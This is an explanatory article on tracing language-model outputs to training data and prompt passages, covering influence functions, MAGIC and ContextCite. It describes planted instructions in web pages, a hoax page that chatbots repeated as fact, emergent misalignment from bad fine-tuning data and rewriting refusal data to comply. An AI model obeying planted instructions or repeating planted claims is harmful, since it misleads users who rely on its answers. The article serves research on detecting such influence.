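# Tracing a language model's output to the input that drove it, in one model and in chains of models

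## What does it mean for an input to drive a model's output?

Attribution means assigning responsibility for all or part of a language model's output to particular inputs. People usually care about sources, which are inputs from outside the model, such as a training example, a web page, the result of a tool call or a user's message. Someone who asks where an answer came from may want to know what caused it or what supports it, and the two can differ.

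### How a language model produces text

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The system picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so a long answer is several hundred rounds of the same step. For a question x, a set of documents C beside it and an answer y of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

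p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | C, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers normally freeze the weights afterwards. The weights hold whatever the model retains from its training text, but not in a form that anyone can read as a list of documents.

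The context is all the text a model reads before and while it writes, including its own earlier output. In a chatbot, it may contain the developer's instructions, the user's question and web pages that a search tool fetched. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and inserting them in the context.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer after layer, as it processes a particular text. The model computes new activations for each question using the same weights. It also combines inserted text with knowledge from training in its activations, and *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) suggests that it reconciles the two mostly in the later layers.

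### Where a cause can lie

It can be hard to tell from the output alone whether a document influenced a model through training or through the context. A training document influences the output through the weights, which were shaped by the whole training set long before anyone asked the question, whereas a document in the context influences the output directly and only within that conversation.

A hoax from February 2026 shows how easily people confuse a model's training data with the text in its context. As the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact.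 The article almost certainly reached their answers through a web search, as text in the context, because training a large model takes weeks or months. Yet Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which discusses the hoax, places the cause in the training data in its title. The distinction matters because a search company can end a page's effect at once by dropping it from its index, whereas a page used in training keeps affecting the model's output until someone retrains or edits the model.

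The third place to look is a message from another model. Developers often connect models in a chain, where each model reads text written by the one before. Each model call is a stage, and the text it passes to the next stage is a message. A message is part of the receiving model's context, and an investigator can delete it as easily as a web page. But the message also has causes, in the weights and context of the model that wrote it, so an investigator who finds that a message drove an answer still has to find what drove the message.

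### The counterfactual effect

The most direct way to ask whether a source drove an output is to take the source away and look again. The counterfactual effect of a source s on an output y is the change in the output's probability:

effect(s) = p(y | C, x) − p(y | C without s, x)

Suppose a chatbot names Germain as the champion with probability 0.80 when his page is in the context and 0.01 when it is absent (the numbers are invented). The effect of the page is the difference, 0.79. A negative effect means that the source made the output less likely. The effect of a training document is measured by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except that document. Retraining a large model once per document would take too much compute, so researchers estimate this effect with influence functions.

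Long answers need a small adjustment, because a product of several hundred probabilities is a vanishingly small number. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), a study of AI search engines, works with logarithms and averages over the tokens:

(1/n) × [log p(y | C, x) − log p(y | C without d, x)]

Here d is one document and y is the answer the model already gave, held fixed word for word. Because the model doesn't write anything new, each document requires only a single pass through the network. The study uses this measure rather than how closely a document resembles the answer, because a page on the subject of the question will resemble the answer whether or not the model used it.

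*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or another AI's answer, influenced a model's answer. The model answers a question once with the information present and four times with it removed. The information counts as influential if the model gave the answer it points to when it was present, and gives that answer at most once in the four tries without it. If three or four of those tries produce the same answer anyway, the information counts as non-influential, and if two do, it is left unscored. A suggestion so bad that the model corrects it also counts as non-influential, even though it changed the answer, because the new answer is not the one suggested.

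An experimenter who compares outputs with and without a source also needs a rule for what "without" means. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) makes this point for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting one's pages into AI answers. The experimenter can delete a document and let the later ones move up, replace it with neutral filler, or replace it with another document. Each choice defines a different comparison, since a model may treat the same passage differently at another position in the context. The rule also has to cover duplicate content. If two pages carry the same press release, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, and both then score near zero although the answer depends on the pair.

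Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) distinguish necessary passages from sufficient ones in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. A passage is necessary if the model goes wrong without it, and sufficient if the model can answer correctly from it without the rest of the context. Neither copy of the press release is necessary, because the other is sufficient.

The hot-dog story soon had copies of this kind. After Germain wrote about his hoax for the BBC, a Business Insider reporter published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the chatbot she tried to fool kept naming Germain. He guessed that the BBC article and several blog posts now supported his claim. By then, removing his original page might have changed the chatbot's answer very little.

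A page's effect on the output depends on the particular model and on whatever else is in the context. CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026) quotes Germain's BBC report, which names Claude as an exception to the chatbots he fooled.

### Support

A source supports a statement if the statement follows from it, whether or not the model used the source. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a user asks about `df.append()`, a command in pandas, a software library for handling tables of data. The context includes a documentation page that correctly states that the command works in version 1.x. A model trained on this fact may well give the right answer with or without the page, in which case the page fully supports the answer but its counterfactual effect is close to zero.

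Germain's page is the opposite case. Chatbots had no basis for calling him a champion eater before he published it, and two of them did afterwards, so the page changed the answer. It also supports the answer in the logical sense, since the ranking follows from what he wrote, but a source can support a statement even when the source is false.

A source can affect a model's answer without supporting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* until someone puts an unrelated passage about medieval poetry before the question. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six language models, which did not use the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of such cases, whether or not the added text was relevant. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested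 a model with 7 billion parameters on questions it had answered correctly on its own. Its score fell by 41.6 percentage points when the experimenters added passages, even though these contained the answer. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the loss may be right answers in different words, and both results concern small or older models. Still, they show that a model's ability to answer a question on its own does not prove that a document had no effect on its output. Testing for an effect requires comparing the model's output with and without the document.

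Researchers disagree about whether the pandas page should get a low score. Trinh and colleagues regard the low score as a failure of the method, because it can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. A system that relies on the score may therefore discard evidence a reader needs to check the output. Zhou and colleagues want the low score, because if a user suggests an answer the model would have given anyway, the model's answer is independent confirmation, and crediting the user would hide that. Most of the disagreement goes away once support and effect have separate names, but one number per source still cannot report both.

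*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes two research communities that use the word "attribution" for different things. Specialists in language processing, one of the two, use it to mean finding a source that supports the output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. The test may be a word-for-word match, a valid paraphrase or entailment, meaning that the statement logically follows from the source. None of these tests involves the model, so if a different model produced the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it.

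People who study training data have used "attribution" to mean finding the examples that led a model to its output. This is called contributive attribution, and its formal definition compares a model with the same model trained without the source. An appendix to the paper that gives this definition extends it to sources in the context, considering what the model would have written without them.

They also distinguish a change in wording from a change in meaning. Suppose a model answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers", but would answer "3,475,000 meters" without some training document. A measure based on the probability of the original text may register an effect, because that wording has become less probable, while a measure based on meaning registers none. If the model instead answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" without the document, both measures could register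 a change, because the exact figure doesn't follow from that answer. The fixed-text score in *The Laws of Context Allocation* and the repeated questioning by Zhou and colleagues differ in much the same way.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, draws a further distinction that matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools, memory and messages. It separates what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. Software logs record what happened, such as which documents the system gave to which step. A step may receive ten items and depend on only one, so to find out what influenced the outcome, someone has to remove or alter an item and run the step again. To judge whether a source supports a claim, a reader has to compare the source's contents with the claim.

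Wang and colleagues work through two awkward cases. In the first, a tool's output changes a decision but doesn't justify the agent's final claim, so the record should show use and dependence but not support. In the second, a false item in an agent's memory triggers an action. Later discovering that the item was false doesn't change the fact that it caused the action.

### Three web pages about a supplier

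The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a company is deciding whether to sign with a new supplier. Model A summarises three web pages: the supplier's own site, a news report about late deliveries and an anonymous forum post alleging unpaid debts. Model B, which reads nothing about the supplier except A's summary, rates the risk as high. Model C reads B's rating and recommends against signing. Which web page drove the recommendation?

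The logs show that all three pages went into A, and that C never received any of them. For influence, an investigator would delete one page, say the forum post, run all three models again many times, and count how often C still advises against signing. In symbols, with a for a summary, b for a rating and c for the recommendation, the quantity to compare with and without the page is

p(c | pages) = Σ p_A(a | pages) × p_B(b | a) × p_C(c | b)

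where the sum runs over every summary A might write and every rating B might give. Support needs no model at all: a person reads each page and judges whether it warrants the advice. The results can easily differ. The news report might be the best reason for caution while the forum post was what tipped the rating.

Tracing influence one link at a time is also unreliable. Suppose the news report changed A's summary, and B's rating depended on that summary. The news report may still not have changed the rating, because the rating may have depended only on a part of the summary that the report left unchanged, such as the sentence about debts. Wang and colleagues therefore describe dependence as "not transitive in general".

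### Who needs the answer

A person checking facts mainly needs support for the claim. Worledge and colleagues point out that a few good sources are enough and that the model need not have seen them. In the supplier case, a court record that no model read would be better evidence about the debts than the forum post.

Someone investigating a planted instruction needs to know which inputs affected the output. If the supplier had hidden a line on its site telling AI systems to rate it as low risk, a search for supporting evidence would miss that line, because the line isn't evidence that the supplier is low risk.

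Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) describes attribution as a way to credit the people behind a work and to help readers decide what to trust. Paying authors for their part in an output demands more of an attribution method. Worledge and colleagues argue that the method must measure contribution and find every major contributor, because leaving one out could have legal consequences.

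Tracing also matters for assigning responsibility. If the company turned down a sound supplier because of a malicious forum post, it will want to know whether to blame the post, the summary or the rating. A log can show that model A passed a summary to model B. But a claim of responsibility depends on the outcome being different without that summary, which, as Wang and colleagues stress, a log cannot show.

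## Can influence functions trace an output to its training data?

An influence function estimates, from the finished model alone, how an output would change if the developer retrained the model without a given training document. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used it in 1974 to study how far one observation can shift an estimate. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), and Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied an approximation of it to large language models in 2023. The results since then are mixed. Influence functions tend to find training text relevant to an output, but they often miss the text that states the fact in question, and deleting the examples they rank highest sometimes changes very little.

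### From leaving out an example to a formula

Suppose a developer trains a model on n examples, z₁ to zₙ. Write θ for the model's weights and L(θ, z) for the loss on an example z, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the text. A low loss therefore means a high probability. Training searches for the weights θ* with the lowest average loss:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [L(θ, z₁) + … + L(θ, zₙ)]

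The output to be explained is the query, written z′. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is the rise in the query's loss when the developer trains without z:

L(θ₋z, z′) − L(θ*, z′)

Here θ₋z stands for the weights that training would produce without z. If the difference is positive, z made the output more probable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the standard way to estimate this difference without retraining, which begins by changing the emphasis on z by a small amount ε:

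θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [L(θ, z₁) + … + L(θ, zₙ)] + ε × L(θ, z)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original weights, and setting ε = −1/n is the same as removing z, because the added term then cancels z's share of the average.

The gradient, written ∇L, is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. At a minimum the total gradient is zero:

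(1/n) × [∇L(θ(ε), z₁) + … + ∇L(θ(ε), zₙ)] + ε × ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so one can differentiate it with respect to ε and then set ε to zero:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × ∇L(θ*, z)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Extra emphasis on one example moves the weights a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but only slightly where it curves sharply, because the other examples soon outweigh it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference.

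A small movement of the weights changes the query's loss by the query's gradient times the movement. Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimate:

influence of z on z′ = (1/n) × ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(θ*, z)

The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. From right to left, the training gradient gives the direction in which z moves the weights, the inverse Hessian determines how far they move, and the query gradient gives the resulting change in the output. Researchers usually drop the 1/n because it is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

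### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and has to fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss L(θ, z) = ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so dθ/dε = 6. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/4, which gives a predicted change in θ of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

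The estimate falls short because it is a straight-line approximation. The exact solution, θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0. For a mean of n numbers, the true movement is (mean − z)/(n − 1) and the estimate is (mean − z)/n, so the estimate falls short by 1/n of the true movement. That is a quarter here and a millionth with a million examples.

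Large datasets don't improve the estimates in the same way when many examples are removed at once. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, to 1.5, but the two separate estimates add up to a fall of only 1.25. The sum is too small because the two numbers are half of the data, and each estimate is calculated as if the other number were still there.

### Approximating the Hessian

Even a small language model has about 100 million weights. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so it has 10¹⁶ entries and is far too large to store or invert. Storing a full gradient for every training example is impractical too. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore compress each gradient into a much shorter list by multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which roughly preserves the products that the formula needs. They also scale the gradients to the same length so that a few very large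 ones don't dominate the ranking. They compare three stand-ins for the Hessian.

Gradient similarity (GradSim) ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is the similarity between the training example's gradient and the query's. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also makes the query more probable. GradSim needs far less compute than the other options.

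TrackStar estimates a substitute for H from the compressed gradients. It measures which directions are large across the training examples and queries as a whole and reduces their weight in the score. This takes one pass over the training data.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closest to the derivation. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information, which never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant so that the matrix can be inverted. It then approximates each layer's matrix separately by combining two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 10 million between them. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and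 colleagues used, makes another pass over the data to correct the curvature in each direction. In a side test by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction hardly changed average precision (56.1% against 55.9%).

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes the model is at a true minimum of the loss, which language models rarely reach. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The constant that K-FAC adds makes the calculation possible, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that such fixes change what the formula estimates. Roughly, it estimates how the finished model would shift if someone changed the emphasis on one example while keeping the model close to its present weights and predictions, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

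Training also starts from random weights and shuffles the data at random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If these models differ by more than the effect of one document, comparing a run that includes the document with one that omits it mostly measures chance. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no attribution method can predict this variation from the data. A method can predict the average over many runs, but that average describes the training procedure and doesn't explain why one particular model wrote something.

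Group effects are the remaining problem. If two training documents state the same fact, scores for individual documents can miss their joint effect, as with the two copies of the press release.

### Replaying the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom deal with randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. The finished model then depends only on the training examples, so one can ask how this specific model would have differed without some of them. Their method, MAGIC, is an unrolling method, which means it treats training as a long series of updates and doesn't assume that training ended at a minimum. It works backwards from the last update to the first, calculating at each one how a change in the emphasis on each example would have carried through to the output. Adding up these effects over all updates gives the exact derivative that the usual formula only approximates.

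To test MAGIC, researchers removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 means they are no better than guessing. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached 0.96 on a small image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25. It reached 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. This result is for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Accuracy falls when 20% of the data is removed, because even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line approximation of how the loss changes.

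Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is feasible for one output of a small model but not for a thousand outputs of a large one. The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects, and many standard procedures don't work this way. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the data used in those steps then gets no score.

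Unrolling methods that need less compute approximate the same calculation, with less success. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced much of their error to formulas that describe plain gradient descent, whereas developers nearly always train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with real retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 in one setting. For the larger Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but reached only 0.28 at the highest. The error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the number of updates between an example and the end of training, so documents from early in a long run are the hardest to score.

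### A test with filtered training data

High-scoring examples often look plausible, but that doesn't show that the model learned from them. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every sentence that contained it from the training corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. As far as two training runs can show, the knowledge needed to answer those questions came from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each question were among those removed.

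The GPT-2-style models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another model was trained on Wikipedia to test facts. Each grammar question was a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", or "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Other pairs tested word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") and words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. A fact was a relation between two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and the filter removed every sentence that mentioned both. It also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

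The table gives the results of Sindlinger and colleagues for the largest models. The last column uses the best of the three approximations.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Removed sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few …" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
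| "Himself", "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | at most 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. The fact results rest on less evidence than the grammar results, because filtering made the models lose only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other.

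These percentages come from a favourable setup. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence in a pair minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels much of what the two have in common. Someone investigating a real answer seldom has a matching wrong answer, or knows which one is right. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, for "there are few" and for word order, but not for the other two patterns.

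The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no model. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% for "himself" and "herself", presumably because the two sentences in a pair differ only in that word. It matched the best influence method on word order and did worse on the rest. On facts, though, the comparison is unfair to BM25. With the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting one sentence's score from the other's leaves only the country names to search for. BM25 did much better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone. Earlier work on facts, including the 2025 paper that introduced TrackStar, had also found that BM25 was better at retrieving text that states the fact.

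Keyword search can't necessarily replace influence functions. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They tested how well one method's scores predict which of two training examples another method ranks higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind, such as two that use gradients. Keyword matches and gradient scores mostly pick out different examples.

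### Are the other examples mistakes?

A sentence outside the removed set counts as a miss in this test, but it may still have influenced the model. Many of the misses were partly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" also ties a male pronoun to "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. A model may well learn from frequent mentions of Paris that "Paris" is a likely answer to questions about capitals. Other results look more like errors of the method. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which exaggerates the importance of a name in a very short text.

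In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect examples matter by removing them and retraining, for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model without them. For every phenomenon and all five starting models, this lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less. The effect was specific, since removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

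This is good evidence that influence functions can find real causes that a keyword search would miss, and that the precision figures above understate how well they work. But the evidence concerns groups of 60,000 sentences in models with about 67 million weights, and it doesn't show that the top-ranked sentence was responsible for anything.

### Why facts are hard to find

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that influence functions do badly on facts partly because many documents can state the same fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but 45% when fifty did. TRAK, a related method, fell from about 90% to below 10%,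 and to nearly zero when the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the question. BM25 stayed strong throughout, though the invented names made the right documents easy for it to find.

The usual loss is part of the explanation, because its gradient at each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with probability 0.99, this factor multiplies the gradient at that word by 0.01. The words that state the fact then contribute almost nothing to the document's score, which mostly reflects the words around them.

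Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using a different loss, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)], and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, plain gradient similarity then recovered 100% of the correct documents, up from 1%. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points. They also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the largest deletions, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, once they also added the token selection, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. So some of the poor results for facts come from how researchers have applied the formula. The tests cover only one-token answers, and researchers have to guess how many tokens to keep when they don't know the right documents in advance.

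### From a sentence to a trait

A developer may want to know why a model flatters its users, and no single sentence captures that. Influence scores for one flattering reply tend to favour training text with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query. They first find a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait, for example by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. If a(x) stands for the activations at one layer for a text x, the strength of the trait in x is f(x) = v · a(x), and the new score is

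concept influence of z = ∇f(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(θ*, z)

The gradient of the trait takes the place of the gradient of the output's loss, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

They tested it on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as poor medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was benign. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained, and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept influence did best on all four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B. A much simpler score, the product of v with the activations for each training example, was often about as good as ordinary influence functions, and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with their 1,161.

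The method depends on a good direction for the trait, and the harmful share of an ordinary dataset is probably much smaller than half. It is also used to find the training data behind a tendency rather than a particular output.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If influence scores measure what they are derived to measure, deleting the highest-scoring examples should weaken a behaviour, and giving them more weight should strengthen it. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and the behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no answer. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples expected to help this behaviour most and the 2.5% expected to harm it most. In one of the harmful examples, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar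 "or not something you know", and the response offered a vague comparison instead of declining.

Deleting these examples or doubling their emphasis had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues then rewrote the responses in the same examples but kept the instructions. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were direct answers. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

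They repeated the test with refusal of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped most lowered the score to 0.825, no more than deleting random examples, which lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the supposedly important examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten.

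The formula describes the effect of deletion, so this result counts against reading the scores as counterfactual effects, at least in fine-tuning. A rewritten response has a different gradient, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the influence estimate doesn't predict its effect. The success of rewriting therefore isn't evidence for the formula, though it does show that the ranking finds examples on the relevant subject. Dai and colleagues got clear effects from deletion, but they trained small models from scratch. A likely reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues started from models that had already learned something about declining to answer, and that still had plenty of similar examples to learn from after the deletion.

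### Sources in the prompt

An influence function compares training examples by taking a derivative with respect to the weight on each one, while holding the prompt fixed. In the supplier example, the prompt contains the three web pages, and the query is those pages followed by model A's summary. The ranking might include old news articles about insolvent companies or examples of how to write a summary, but it has no entry for the forum post.

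The ranking also has a top ten for every output, even when the cause wasn't in the training data. If someone had computed influence scores for the chatbots' claim about Germain, the list might well have contained real training articles about eating contests, although the cause was almost certainly his web page. To find out which web page mattered, an investigator has to keep the weights fixed and change the prompt. Influence scores also require access to the weights and the training data, which for most commercial chatbots only the developer has. And if another model wrote one of the training texts on the list, the scores don't show what that model had read.

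## How can an output be traced to a passage in the prompt?

Context attribution applies influence estimation to the prompt, scoring each part by its effect on the model's output. This requires no retraining, so anyone who can run the model and see its output probabilities can directly measure the effect of deleting a passage.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each passage in turn and checks how the output changes. It takes one run of the model per passage, so testing every sentence of a Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, a common set of test questions, would take an average of 166 runs.

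### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, introduced context attribution under that name, along with a method that deletes many passages at a time:

1. Split the context into d passages, usually sentences, and pick a statement in the model's response to explain.
2. Delete a random subset of the passages, keeping each one with probability 1/2. Write vᵢ = 1 if passage i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
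3. Run the model on the shortened context and record the probability p of the original statement, leaving the question and the earlier part of the response unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random subsets, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts p from the v's, and read its weights as the scores.

The linear model is

log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the logit of p. It converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, as a sum of weights can. The logits of 0.1 and 0.9 are about −2.2 and 2.2, so a sentence with a weight of 4.4 can raise the statement's probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

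With 32 runs and perhaps 100 sentences, ordinary regression has too little data to settle the weights. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, with strength λ, so most weights end up at exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d passages matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k × log d, so a much longer context needs only slightly more runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

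Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring passages and measuring how far the log-probability of the statement fell, and by checking whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. On questions and news summaries, with the small open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning or the model's attention. The runs take about 32 times as much computation as writing the response, but they can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the response.

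ContextCite was also tested on documents with planted instructions, and it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained a planted string meant to cause a refusal. ContextCite gave the top score instead to a sentence from the original article, about a man who burned himself to death in protest at the Vietnam War. Phi-3-mini refused even without the planted string, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

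### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, like the two copies of the press release. The model gives its answer with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains A, B or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Leave-one-out then gives each passage a score of zero.

Leave-one-out can miss an attack. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a user asks when the second season of the TV series *Andor* comes out. One page gives the date, 22 April 2025, and another contains an instruction to ignore everything else and output that same date. Removing either page alone would not change the answer, so leave-one-out would not identify either page as its source.

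The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players, avoids the double zero. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, and note how much the probability rises when passage i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [p(earlier passages and i) − p(earlier passages)]

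Whichever of passages A and B is added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each passage 0.4. These values add up to 0.8, the full difference in probability between having the context and not having it.

The effect of one passage can also depend on another. Suppose passage A states that Alice is taller than Bob, passage B states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the answer is that Alice is taller than Charlie. The probability of that answer is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 with one or neither. The table compares the two cases.

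| Question | Same fact twice | Two steps of an argument |
|---|---|---|
| How far does deleting only A lower the probability? | 0 | 0.8 |
| How far does adding A to an empty context raise it? | 0.8 | 0 |
| How far does deleting both passages lower it? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| What is A's average contribution over all orders (its Shapley value)? | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley value is 0.4 in both cases, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether the model would have given the same answer without A. It is still a reasonable way to divide credit or payment. Leave-one-out gives the right answer to the investigator's question in both columns. Its zero is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

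ContextCite has trouble with copies too. Given enough random deletions and no penalty, its linear model assigns each copy a weight of 2.2. It then predicts a probability of 0.96 with both copies, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, but the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The weights correctly rank both copies well above an irrelevant passage, but the predicted effect of deleting one copy is wrong. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues expected this kind of failure and suggest holding out a few deletions to check the linear model's predictions before trusting its scores.

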